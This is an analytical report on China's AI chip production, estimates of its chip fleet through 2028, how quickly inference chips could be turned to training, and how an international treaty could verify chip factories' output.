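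Part of the gap may come from how analysts compare chips. Nvidia designed the B300 to be especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, and at that precision one B300 equals 6.75 Ascend 950s. By that measure, Huawei's 1.07 million 950s equal about 159,000 B300s, which is just inside the range that Feith cited, even before counting any 910Cs. The 950s compare better on 8-bit speed. Negotiators who estimated output by one measure and set a quota by another could be wrong by a factor of two, even if no one cheated.

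The groups making these estimates also have a stake in the results. The Council on Foreign Relations and the Institute for Progress publish their figures in support of export controls, and low Chinese output suggests that the controls work. Huawei wants customers to believe that it can supply them. Huawei's share of production is small on every estimate here, but its absolute output has grown faster than several American analysts expected.

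### What China already has

In ChinaTalk's April 2026 count, Chinese-made chips provided about a third of the computing capacity that China could use and half of the capacity inside the country. The count came to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A ChinaTalk analyst tried to check it by estimating how much computing China's AI services needed, and got about 2.8 million. But the analyst had already seen the 2.7 million figure and described the method as partly guesswork, so the agreement isn't strong evidence that the count is right.

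The total has since grown to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in the autumn of 2026, according to an Institute for Progress estimate reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The Hindustan Times reports that the institute attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to rented chips and a fifth to smuggled ones. If legal imports have stayed near the 460,000 that ChinaTalk counted, they make up another tenth, and chips made in China make up the remaining 45 percent or so.

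ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at about a fifth in November 2026. Among chips in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share is a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Chinese-made chips therefore currently matter less for frontier training than their number suggests.

The Chinese and US governments are both now pushing up the domestic share of the AI chips China uses. China has barred state-funded data centers that were less than 30 percent complete from buying foreign chips (FDD 2025) and has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200. A new US rule requires a license to supply chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had expected the capacity Chinese companies rent to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents to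 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Strict enforcement would prevent most of that growth.

Most Ascend chips made before 2026 contain foreign memory, and many contain foreign processors, so past output is a poor guide to what China could make alone. The chips already in reserve still count in full, since chips with foreign parts work as well after a breakout as before it.

### What the chips are used for

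DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents, at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that DeepSeek will use them mainly to run its models and has no current plans to train on them. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei had confirmed the order when Hardwareluxx wrote about it. Huawei may need more than a year to fill the order, because a memory shortage limits 950DT production to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026.

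This site would count as an ordinary inference center under a treaty that limits only training. But Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well, so the site would also add to China's breakout reserve. The chips are only part of DeepSeek's plans for the region, which would eventually need about a gigawatt of electricity.

The Straits Times reports that China's frontier laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic chips to run them. Half of Huawei's 2026 output is the 950PR, a chip it sells for one stage of inference. In December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950s, along with two hours of measurements from live service.

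The laboratories have practical reasons for this division. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for several years, though they can train on Chinese ones, with drawbacks, if they have to.

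Some Chinese companies already train models on domestic chips. Meituan, a delivery company, said in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 of them, and Alibaba expects to train more of its Qwen models on its own processors because of the new American rule. The servers at Huawei's own data center in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, are meant for training and inference. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that the site can supply its AI equipment with up to 286 megawatts but has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American AI data center. The preference for Nvidia could therefore weaken quickly, and treaty negotiators shouldn't assume that Huawei's Ascend chips can do only inference.

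### Three possible fleets at the end of 2028

The estimates above support a rough range for the stock of AI chips inside China at the end of 2028. All three cases start with about 0.8 million Chinese-made H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2026, slightly less than ChinaTalk counted that April, and add 1.1 million for 2026. The totals are a little high because they don't subtract chips that wear out. They also exclude rented chips, which foreign governments could cut off.

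In the low case, Chinese makers use only Chinese HBM from 2027. Huawei makes about 0.4 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 1 million in 2028. The 2027 number is a guess between Epoch AI's figures for 2026 and 2028. Other Chinese makers get as much computing power per unit of HBM as Huawei does. No more foreign chips enter China.

The middle case adds 750,000 chips a year with slower memory, first 950PRs and then 960PRs, and assumes the 960PR won't need HBM either. Smugglers bring in 300,000 H100-equivalents a year in 2027 and 2028.

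In the high case, China's output of computing power doubles each year, which is close to the growth in Huawei's chip count from 2025 to 2026. SMIC would need about 36,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2028 if it didn't improve on the 950's yields and densities. Huawei and its rivals would need about twice as much memory as in the middle case. Smuggling continues at the same rate, and Beijing also lets in the 2 million H200s that American rules might allow.

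| Million H100-equivalents | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-made, start of 2026 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chinese output, 2026 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Chinese output, 2027 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Chinese output, 2028 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Foreign chips in China, end of 2028 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| **Fleet, end of 2028** | **5.4** | **7.4** | **12.5** |

In the middle case, China has 3.1 million domestically made H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. The Institute for Progress forecast that China would have 8.8 million in total in 2027, about 65 percent of them designed in the United States, which implies the same number of domestic chips. The two calculations share some evidence, so their agreement is only a limited check. The fleet could also be smaller than in the low case, at about 4.4 million, if CXMT delivered half the expected memory in both years.

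All of these fleets are small by American standards. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. But a million H100-equivalents could in theory perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days, and even the low fleet is more than five times that size.

Under the same assumptions, China has about 3.3 million H100-equivalents on its territory at the end of 2026. If it signed a treaty at that point limiting only training, its breakout reserve could grow over two years by about 60 percent in the low case and almost fourfold in the high case. Chinese factories would account for all of the growth in the low case, 85 percent in the middle case and about 70 percent in the high case. A production quota would therefore cover most of the increase, but in the high case more than 2 million foreign chips could still enter the country.

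## How quickly chips bought for inference could be turned to training

China's inference chips are a breakout reserve only if the state could train a large model on them soon after deciding to. Based on raw computing power alone, it could do so within months, using a small part of its fleet. An actual training run would take longer, and negotiators could slow it further, for example by limiting the links between chips.

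### The basic calculation

The length of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the computing power that the chips actually deliver:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for each other.

DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, gives the chip's speed as 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a Huawei paper, reports 30 percent utilization on about 6,000 older Ascend chips. At that utilization, DeepSeek's chips would deliver 160,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3, or 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

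They would reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take about a day. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025, would take about 120 days. With 750,000 chips, the number of 950PRs that Huawei planned to make in 2026, the same run would take 26 days. Developers have probably carried out larger runs since, which would take proportionally longer.

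| Utilization | 10²⁴ FLOP on 160,000 chips | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 160,000 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP on 750,000 chips | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 750,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 hours | 362 days | 3.7 hours | 77 days |
| 18% | 10 hours | 201 days | 2.1 hours | 43 days |
| 30% | 6 hours | 121 days | 1.2 hours | 26 days |
| 40% | 4 hours | 90 days | 0.9 hours | 19 days |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to aim for utilization above 40 percent and to look for faults if it falls below 30. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 18 percent on Nvidia's B300, one of the best chips available.

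Thirty percent of top speed may also be too high for the 950. Xu said a system of 8,192 950DTs would train 17 times as fast as Huawei's earlier system of 384 Ascend 910Cs. But the new system's top speed is about 27 times as high, partly because its chips can use 8-bit arithmetic. If the older system ran at 30 percent, the new one would run at about 19 percent, and DeepSeek's chips would need about 190 days for the larger run. This assumes Huawei compared the two systems on the same model.

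The chip may be slower than announced. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* reports that the card sold with the 950PR performs 1.56 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second, while Huawei had promised 2 × 10¹⁵. If its 8-bit speed fell short by the same proportion, 750,000 chips would need 33 days instead of 26. Developers who found 8-bit training unstable would have to use 16-bit arithmetic, probably at half the speed.

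Older chips such as the 910C would do nearly as well. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists 378.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each of the chip's two dies. At 30 percent utilization, 160,000 of these chips would finish the larger run in 159 days.

None of these runs needs the whole fleet. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips provide about 2.5 percent of the computing capacity estimated to be located in China at the end of 2026. A government could probably divert that many without most customers noticing. It is less clear whether it could make them work together on one model.

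### Training runs on Ascend chips

Chinese developers have already trained large models on Ascends. Yin (2025) and 51 co-authors trained Pangu Ultra, a Huawei model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's cap. The team had to change the model's design to prevent sudden jumps in its error during training.

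Huawei's next paper, *Pangu Ultra MoE*, describes a model with 718 billion parameters, only some of which it uses for each token. Engineers raised utilization from about 19 percent to 30 percent by reorganizing the work. A state that began with poorly adapted software might therefore lose more than a third of its chips' potential output until its engineers did similar work.

Huawei is no longer the only developer to train at this scale. China Telecom's laboratory reports in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) that it trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs taken from a larger production cluster, and that it is now training one with about a trillion. At 30 percent utilization, 8,192 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days but need more than eight years to reach 5 × 10²⁶. A breakout run of that size would need a cluster many times larger than any in these papers.

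Huawei also says it trained the 505-billion-parameter openPangu-2.0-Pro entirely on the older Ascend 910B. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed.

Other teams have used Ascends for post-training, which continues the training of an existing model and usually takes much less computation. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), researchers post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 128 910Cs and completed all 800 steps without a numerical failure. The Shenzhen government says that a cluster of 1,000 910Cs was used to post-train a much larger DeepSeek model, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training matters because a state breaking out could start from a model it already had, but neither result shows that 100,000 chips could train a new model from the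 beginning.

The best-known failure is DeepSeek's abandoned attempt to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. A year after the first Pangu papers, Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The successes are also reported by developers with an interest in reporting them, and companies rarely publish accounts of failed runs.

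Even inference on Ascends can take a lot of engineering. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes a team's work to run two large models on 16 Ascend cards. The team got both models working, but it had to patch the source code twelve times, turn off several features that made the chips faster, and work around repeated hardware faults. A company that serves customers on Ascends has to solve many such problems, so an inference business gives a state some of the experience it would need for training.

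### Getting 100,000 chips to work together

Inference needs relatively few chips for each copy of a model. *TeleChat to Xing4* modeled its 285-billion-parameter system running on 32 chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and the slowest can delay all the others.

How the chips are arranged matters even in a small cluster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that assigning work to machines at random can make a run on 512 chips two to three times slower by congesting the network. It recommends using machines close together in the network. An inference operator has less reason to keep large blocks of neighboring chips free, so it might have to move many customers' jobs before training could begin.

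Huawei's designs would make it easier to switch chips from inference to training. Huawei links up to 8,192 950DTs into one system, called a SuperPoD, so DeepSeek's planned fleet would fill about 20. Epoch AI explains that chips in the same cabinet have the fastest connections, while traffic between distant chips passes through shared links that may become congested. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to estimate how much this would slow training.

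Slow memory could make the 950PR worse at training. Huawei recommends the 950DT for training, and although the two chips have the same announced link speed, the 950PR's memory is less than half as fast. But Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference that processes the prompt, and training also processes many tokens at once, so the chip might train better than Huawei's recommendation implies. The Ascend training runs described above all used older chips, so they aren't evidence of how much the slower memory would matter.

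Hardware failures add delay because a run usually has to restart from a saved copy of the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports 21 percent utilization during steady training, but the slow period after each restart lowered the average to 18 percent, reducing output by about a seventh. A run with far more chips would have more failures, though Xu says Huawei has made its optical links 100 times more reliable.

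A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 47 times as much compute as Pangu Ultra's and would also need more data. If developers enlarged the model and the data in equal proportion, they would need about 90 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as Pangu Ultra used. They could collect most of this text before the breakout, with few AI chips, and could also assemble the staff in advance. The Pangu Ultra paper lists 52 authors, which suggests that the core team need not be enormous, although a breakout would also need many people to run the data centers.

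### Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference

Developers now train many models partly by reinforcement learning. A model generates attempts at a task, such as fixing a program, and software scores them. The developers then adjust the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so chips installed to serve customers are well suited to it.

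China Telecom divides the work between two groups of Ascends. One generates attempts while the other updates the model, and neither has to wait for the other. The system starts more attempts than it needs, so a few slow ones don't hold up the next update. It can also pause an unfinished attempt and resume it with the updated model. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the speed of this kind of training depends partly on the supply of finished attempts, so extra inference chips can directly speed it up.

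Inference could take up much of the chips' time when a model is trained on its own output. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which chips run at 40 percent utilization for training and 20 percent for inference. At those rates, inference would take 40 percent of the chips' time if developers trained once on every token the model generated, and 87 percent if they trained on only one attempt in ten. These figures are illustrative, and the real share depends on the task and the method.

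This makes a training cap harder to define and enforce. If the cap leaves out the attempts, a developer could do most of the computation for a new model without it counting toward the cap. If the cap includes them, inspectors have to find out whether a model writing computer code is working for a customer or producing training material. Kimpson's electrical detector could not show which, because it distinguishes training from inference and the chips would be doing inference in both cases.

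This also means that a state breaking out could use much of its fleet for training without new wiring. In the example where developers keep one attempt in ten, only 13 percent of the chips' time goes to updating the model, the part that most needs fast links. Reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from, but a state under a training cap would still have its existing models.

### Limiting the links between chips

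Most of the traffic in large training runs comes from keeping many copies of a model identical. Each group of chips processes different data and calculates a correction, called a gradient, for every parameter. The groups then combine their gradients and update their copies of the model. In inference, a group receives a question and sends back an answer, which requires sending far less data.

Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent training. Operators would divide their chips into pods of 128 with fast connections inside each pod but only 1 megabit per second between pods. Links in data centers often carry more than 400,000 times as much.

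They base the limit on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients takes up about 810 gigabytes. The pods exchange a set every 6.2 seconds, so each pod has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. For inference, they estimate that a pod can read 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that requires only 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less than training.

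Developers can reduce the training traffic by exchanging updates less often and compressing them. Scher and Thiergart assume that each method cuts traffic a hundredfold, so a pod would need 13.1 megabytes per second. Their limit allows about a hundredth of that, which would make training about 100 times slower and stretch a 120-day run to more than 30 years.

A developer could instead put different layers of the model in different pods. The pods would then exchange each token's intermediate results rather than gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that the limit would allow 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Meta trained Llama at about 2.6 million tokens per second.

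Under the limit, loading Llama into a pod would take about 75 days, so the proposal includes a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors and cameras would monitor the switch, and metal enclosures might be needed to block hidden radio links. Models that produce images or video could exceed the limit, so operators might have to run them under separate supervision. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could have the system ready in less than two years.

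The limit would also restrict reinforcement learning less than ordinary training. Sending China Telecom's 285-billion-parameter model to a pod over the slow link, at one byte per parameter, would take 26 days. But the operator could send an updated model whenever the switch opened, and the pod could use it to generate attempts at tasks for the next two days. Those attempts would come from a slightly outdated model, which might make them less useful. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limit might do little if generating training material came to make up most of the cost of training.

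**Rewiring after a breakout.** Scher and Thiergart say a state could easily reverse the limit but don't estimate how long it would take. If the fast cables were already installed and only a switch blocked them, it might take hours or days. Inspectors would see the change or lose their camera feeds, so other states would get a clear warning but very little extra time.

The delay would be longer if the site had never had a fast network. A full SuperPoD uses 32 of its 160 cabinets for communications, so DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would need about 625 communications cabinets, as well as equipment to link the SuperPoDs. Making and installing this equipment would probably take months, unless the state had stockpiled it. A treaty that relied on link limits should therefore keep fast network equipment out of inference sites and track its production along with chip production.

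China would have more to lose from such a rule than the United States. A 128-chip pod could hold one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, but not Huawei's older 384-chip system or its new SuperPoDs. Huawei links so many chips because each is relatively weak, and large systems can help it run models split across many processors. Defining a pod by computing power would be fairer, since 128 H100s have about as much as 253 Ascend 950s, but Huawei would still have to break up its main product.

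Huawei is moving toward larger clusters. It plans to link as many as 100,000 Ascend chips, according to The Straits Times. Peddie's *Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor* reports that Huawei has also described configurations of 64 SuperPoDs with more than 524,000 chips. Huawei says customers have already installed more than 1,000 of its linked systems, according to *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Most of these are probably smaller, older systems. Moore Threads, another Chinese chipmaker, plans a 100,000-chip cluster with JD Cloud. If Chinese companies buy these systems for inference, they will also get much of the network that training needs.

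### Training across distant sites

A state might have enough chips for a breakout but keep them in dozens of data centers. The methods that weaken a bandwidth limit would help it train across those sites. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each group of chips would need about 105 megabits per second to help train a model the size of Llama, which is within reach of a home internet connection. For a model ten times larger, each group would need about a gigabit per second, and large data centers have much faster links.

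The experiments behind this estimate used much smaller models. In one, a model with 150 million parameters trained about as well as usual when the groups exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. In a follow-up, a model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than with ordinary training when the groups exchanged updates every 125 steps, and worse still when they did so every 500. Another team compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the result, but they were fine-tuning an existing model. Scher and Thiergart multiply the savings from the two methods, which they admit is imprecise.

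These results date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers have probably improved on them. Another hundredfold reduction in traffic would remove nearly all of the slowdown that the 1-megabit limit is meant to cause. Inspectors could respond by making the limit about 17 times lower, because operators can probably compress text to less than one bit per token. But further reductions in traffic could offset the lower limit too.

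Training across distant sites would therefore probably add less time to a breakout than moving the chips to one place would. It would also make the training run harder to stop, since an attack that disabled one data center might only slow it down.

### Hardware built only for inference

Chips that can't train large models at all would be a more lasting barrier. MIRI doubts that today's inference chips meet that standard. A chip with a model's parameters permanently fixed in its circuits would meet it. Training has to change the parameters, so the chip could run that model but not improve it. Its owner would have to replace the hardware to get a different model, so this design would suit only services whose model rarely changes.

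Another option is to build chips in fixed sets that can communicate quickly only with each other. This would work like a bandwidth limit, except that a state couldn't undo it by changing the cables. But the chips could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

Huawei's 950DT shows why companies might resist such designs. Huawei sells the chip for both training and decode, the stage of inference in which a model writes its answer, because both need fast memory and fast links. A chip without those features would be worse at both. A rule for new chips would also leave existing ones in use, as a production quota would.

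### How much time each obstacle adds

The estimates below are for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 160,000 Ascend 950s, which would take about 120 days at 30 percent utilization.

| Obstacle | Added time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization of 18 percent | About 80 days | The average in *Beam Model Technical Report*, close to what Huawei's own figures imply |
| 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic | About 120 days | Assumes half the speed |
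| Badly placed chips | 120 to 240 days if nobody fixes it | The slowdown on 512 chips in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| Adapting software and organizing staff | Weeks to months, less with preparation | A rough judgment, with no published measurement |
| Reopening blocked links | Hours or days | A rough judgment |
| Installing a missing fast network | Months | A rough judgment |
| Replacing chips that can't train | At least eight months | SMIC's production time for an Ascend |

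The first two delays overlap, because 30 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic is only 15 percent of the 8-bit speed. A state could also do much of the software work before it broke out. The draft treaty allows approved training runs below 10²⁴ FLOP, which would let engineers practice on a smaller scale.

If preparation takes three months and utilization is 18 percent, a state using 160,000 chips would finish a training run in about 290 days, including preparation. With 750,000 chips it would need about 130 days, and with 1.5 million about 110. Extra chips save little time once preparation takes longer than the run.

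If the dangerous model needed ten times as much computation, the same three fleets would take 5.7 years, 1.4 years, and 10 months to train it. A limit on chip numbers would then delay training by years, but it would delay the smaller run by months at most unless it kept the fleet very small. The 1.5 million chips in this example are only a tenth of the middle estimate for China's fleet at the end of 2028.

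## Whether chip factories' output can be declared and checked

A production quota, a fleet ceiling and a training cap all depend, to different degrees, on knowing how many chips a country's factories make.

Counting chips after they leave the factory is unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, less than half of the median estimate of the total. Checking serial numbers is also unreliable. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen said journalists had found that smugglers expecting an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers. Scher and Thiergart conclude that tracking chips from manufacture would work better than searching for secret data centers.

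Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that chip factories' output would be easy to check because every company that matters is in the United States, China or a country one of them can control. It says the two governments could tell the factories to supply only licensed customers, and could send auditors from both sides. It also cites an estimate that they could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million frontier chips untraced. Auditing would be much harder if the government that owned or protected a factory wanted to hide some of its output.

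### What a declaration would contain

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring begins at the plants that make logic chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and continues through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation. Article VI covers plants that could make AI chips as well as those that do. But it leaves the hardest parts, including the definition of an AI chip factory and the methods for monitoring one, to an annex that nobody has written. Other proposals don't supply these details. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include inspections of chip factories, but the two that would cap production do not.

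A usable declaration would begin with the address, owner and floor plan of every logic fab, memory plant and packaging plant, and of any other building that shares a production line with one. The state would list each site's machines by type and serial number. Every month it would report how many blank wafers entered the line (wafer starts), how many finished wafers left it, which products were on them, what share of the chips worked, and who received them.

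The number of wafers a plant starts in a month wouldn't match the number it finishes that month, because wafers take so long to make. If a wafer spends eight months in production, as JP Morgan estimates for Ascend chips at SMIC, a line that starts 10,000 a month has about 80,000 unfinished wafers at any time. Inspectors would have to compare January's starts with September's output and count the unfinished wafers. Otherwise the plant could claim that any missing wafer was still in production.

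The initial declaration would also have to cover stocks of parts, such as the processor dies and HBM stacks that Chinese firms bought abroad. Otherwise, a packaging plant could build chips from parts held in an undeclared warehouse, and every working factory's accounts would still balance.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives the most detailed outline of an inspection system, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. Inspectors at each advanced fab would keep accounts of AI chips and the machines that make them, check that the building matched its declared design, look for undeclared machines, place instruments on the production line, and watch the gates continuously. Machine makers would report what they built and sold, and the few largest might also have cameras and gate monitoring. For a Chinese fab, the reports would have to come from Chinese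 machine makers as well as ASML.

### What inspectors could count at each step

| Step | What inspectors could count | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Machine makers | Machines and major spare parts sold | Customers, and how far Chinese toolmakers have progressed |
| Logic fab | Blank wafers in, finished wafers out, lithography machines | Sequence of production steps, total output, customers' designs |
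| Wafer testing | Working and failed dies | Yield, and test programs that reveal how a processor works |
| Memory plant | Finished HBM stacks | Stacking method and yield |
| Packaging plant | Processors and memory stacks in, working and failed units out | Bonding method and losses |
| Server assembly | Chips installed in each server | Customers and network design |

The least intrusive method is to estimate a fab's capacity from outside the production process. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests calculating the most chips a site could make from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This limit is loose because output also depends on how many times each wafer passes through the machines. Suppose one machine can handle 150,000 passes a month. If each wafer needs 30 passes, the machine can serve 5,000 wafers, but if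 each needs 40, it can serve only 3,750. A fab that claimed 40 passes when it needed 30 could hide a quarter of its output. The true number of passes is also one of a fab's most valuable secrets, especially at SMIC, which prints its finest layers in several passes.

Counting wafers at the gate is more accurate and reveals less. Fabs commonly move wafers in boxes of 25, so 10,000 wafers a month would fill 400 boxes, or about 13 a day. Two or three inspectors could count the wafers, seal the boxes and record where they went, without seeing the machines or knowing the recipe. But they wouldn't know how many chips on each wafer worked.

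Yield is probably the figure fabs would least like to disclose. It largely determines what each chip costs, so a customer could use it to bargain and a competitor could use it to set prices. SMIC's yield would also show Washington how well its export controls were working, and a breakdown by production step could show which machine to restrict next. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes the general problem as a tradeoff between transparency and security, because disclosing the information that proves a state is complying may also make that state less secure.

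A neutral organization could limit the damage by reading the detailed records and telling governments only whether the totals agree. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral verifiers and privacy-protecting ways to share data. The paper mainly addresses chip tampering, and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. The same organization could check both the totals and the chips, since a treaty that relied on security features inside chips would need inspectors to examine samples anyway. Wasil and colleagues suggest taking some of those samples midway through production.

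### How a small error in yield hides many chips

A fab that makes processor dies of 600 square millimeters, somewhat smaller than those in Huawei's Ascend 910C, prints about 90 on a standard wafer. At 10,000 wafers a month, it prints 10.8 million dies a year. If 45 percent of them work but the fab declares 40 percent, it reports 4.32 million working dies when it has 4.86 million. The 540,000 undeclared dies are enough for 270,000 chips with two dies each.

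The declared output would be enough for 2.16 million chips, so the fab would have hidden another 270,000. If each hidden chip were as powerful as a 910C, they would add about 213,000 H100-equivalents in one year. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, these could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 55 days. A difference of five percentage points in yield wouldn't look suspicious, since the reported yield of SMIC's Ascend line has doubled before.

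The count of wafers at the gate would be correct, so it wouldn't expose the fraud. Inspectors could check the declared yield by taking custody of the failed dies. The declared yield implies that 6.48 million dies failed. If the fab had removed the working dies it had reported as failures, 540,000 dies would be missing. If it had left them in to collect later, one in twelve of the supposed failures would work, and testing 50 at random would have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one.

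A determined cheat could fill the gap in the pile with scraps from other wafers, so inspectors would have to photograph or mark each wafer before anyone cut it up. They would also need a test program they trusted, because the fab could supply one that failed good dies. Some dies work only in part. Chipmakers often sell processors with their faulty sections switched off, so a die too damaged for the best version of a chip might be usable in a slower one. The simplest rule would be to destroy every failed die under supervision, whatever was wrong with it, though engineers would want to keep a few to find out why they had failed.

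### Checking the fab against the memory and packaging plants

An undeclared processor still needs memory and packaging to work, so counts at the memory and packaging plants provide a check on the fab's declared output. If each processor takes eight memory stacks, the declared processors would need 17.3 million stacks a year, but the processors actually made would need 19.4 million. To hide the extra processors, the memory plant would have to conceal more than two million stacks and the packaging plant 270,000 finished units. Both plants would need false records that matched the fab's, and staff who kept quiet.

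A packaging plant can also hide chips when the fab and the memory plant report honestly. Suppose it assembles 2.16 million units and claims that 20 percent failed when only 15 percent did. It would then have 108,000 undeclared working chips. Inspectors should therefore collect failed units as well as failed dies. The units would be easier to collect, because there would be a few hundred thousand of them instead of millions, and each already has its processor and memory attached.

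The check on memory is weaker for Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which probably uses phone-type memory instead of HBM. A memory plant could make the parts for 270,000 extra 950PRs without producing any extra HBM, and those parts would be hard to notice among the parts for tens of millions of phones. Inspectors would have to rely on checks at the fab and the packaging plant for these chips. Smuggled or stockpiled HBM weakens the memory check in a similar way.

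These checks work best against a company that is cheating without its government's knowledge. If Beijing organized the fraud, it could tell SMIC, the memory maker CXMT and the packaging companies what to report. But many more people would then know about the fraud, and Scher and Thiergart say interviews and whistleblower programs could help verify chip production. Those methods would be much less reliable in a country that punishes whistleblowers harshly.

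### Does a concentrated supply chain make this easy?

Scher and colleagues say that the AI chip industry would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret because so few firms are in it. They say TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and they think only two or three of its plants run the process used for most AI chips. Scher and Thiergart say that fewer than 20 facilities make the newest AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging these chips need, and that no other firm can match its scale or yield.

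When there are few chip factories, inspectors have few places to visit, and when those factories rely on few suppliers, foreign governments can stop production in a country that refuses inspection. Both conditions hold for most of the world, but China has built its own industry largely to escape dependence on foreign suppliers. SMIC makes logic chips without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, CXMT is replacing the Korean memory makers, and Chinese companies do their own packaging. Scher and colleagues mention China's emerging supply chain as a caveat but still think monitoring is feasible. They are probably right that there are few places to inspect, since one company makes most of China's advanced AI processors, but monitoring them is easy only if China lets inspectors in.

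The machines are also less informative in China, where SMIC makes Ascend processors with deep ultraviolet machines. McGuire (2025) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that countries need the most advanced equipment to make the most advanced chips, and Wasil and colleagues point out that an inspector who found an extreme ultraviolet machine would know roughly what a plant could make. But a plant without one could still make AI chips. Fabs that make ordinary chips also use deep ultraviolet machines, so negotiators couldn't ban them or treat each one as evidence of AI chip production.

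ASML's monopoly may not last either. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) relays a Reuters investigation that found Chinese scientists had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. Former ASML engineers worked on it under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. OODA Loop, relaying the same investigation, dates the prototype to early 2025 and says it fills nearly a whole factory floor. Reuters published its findings in December, so the project stayed out of the news for most of a year. One prototype can't supply a chip industry, but the case shows that China can hide important work on chip machinery, at least from the public.

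SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei obtained wafers from TSMC through other firms, so the concentration of chip production did not keep TSMC's output under control. TSMC could have counted every wafer correctly without knowing who would use them. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm the final customer as well as the number of chips.

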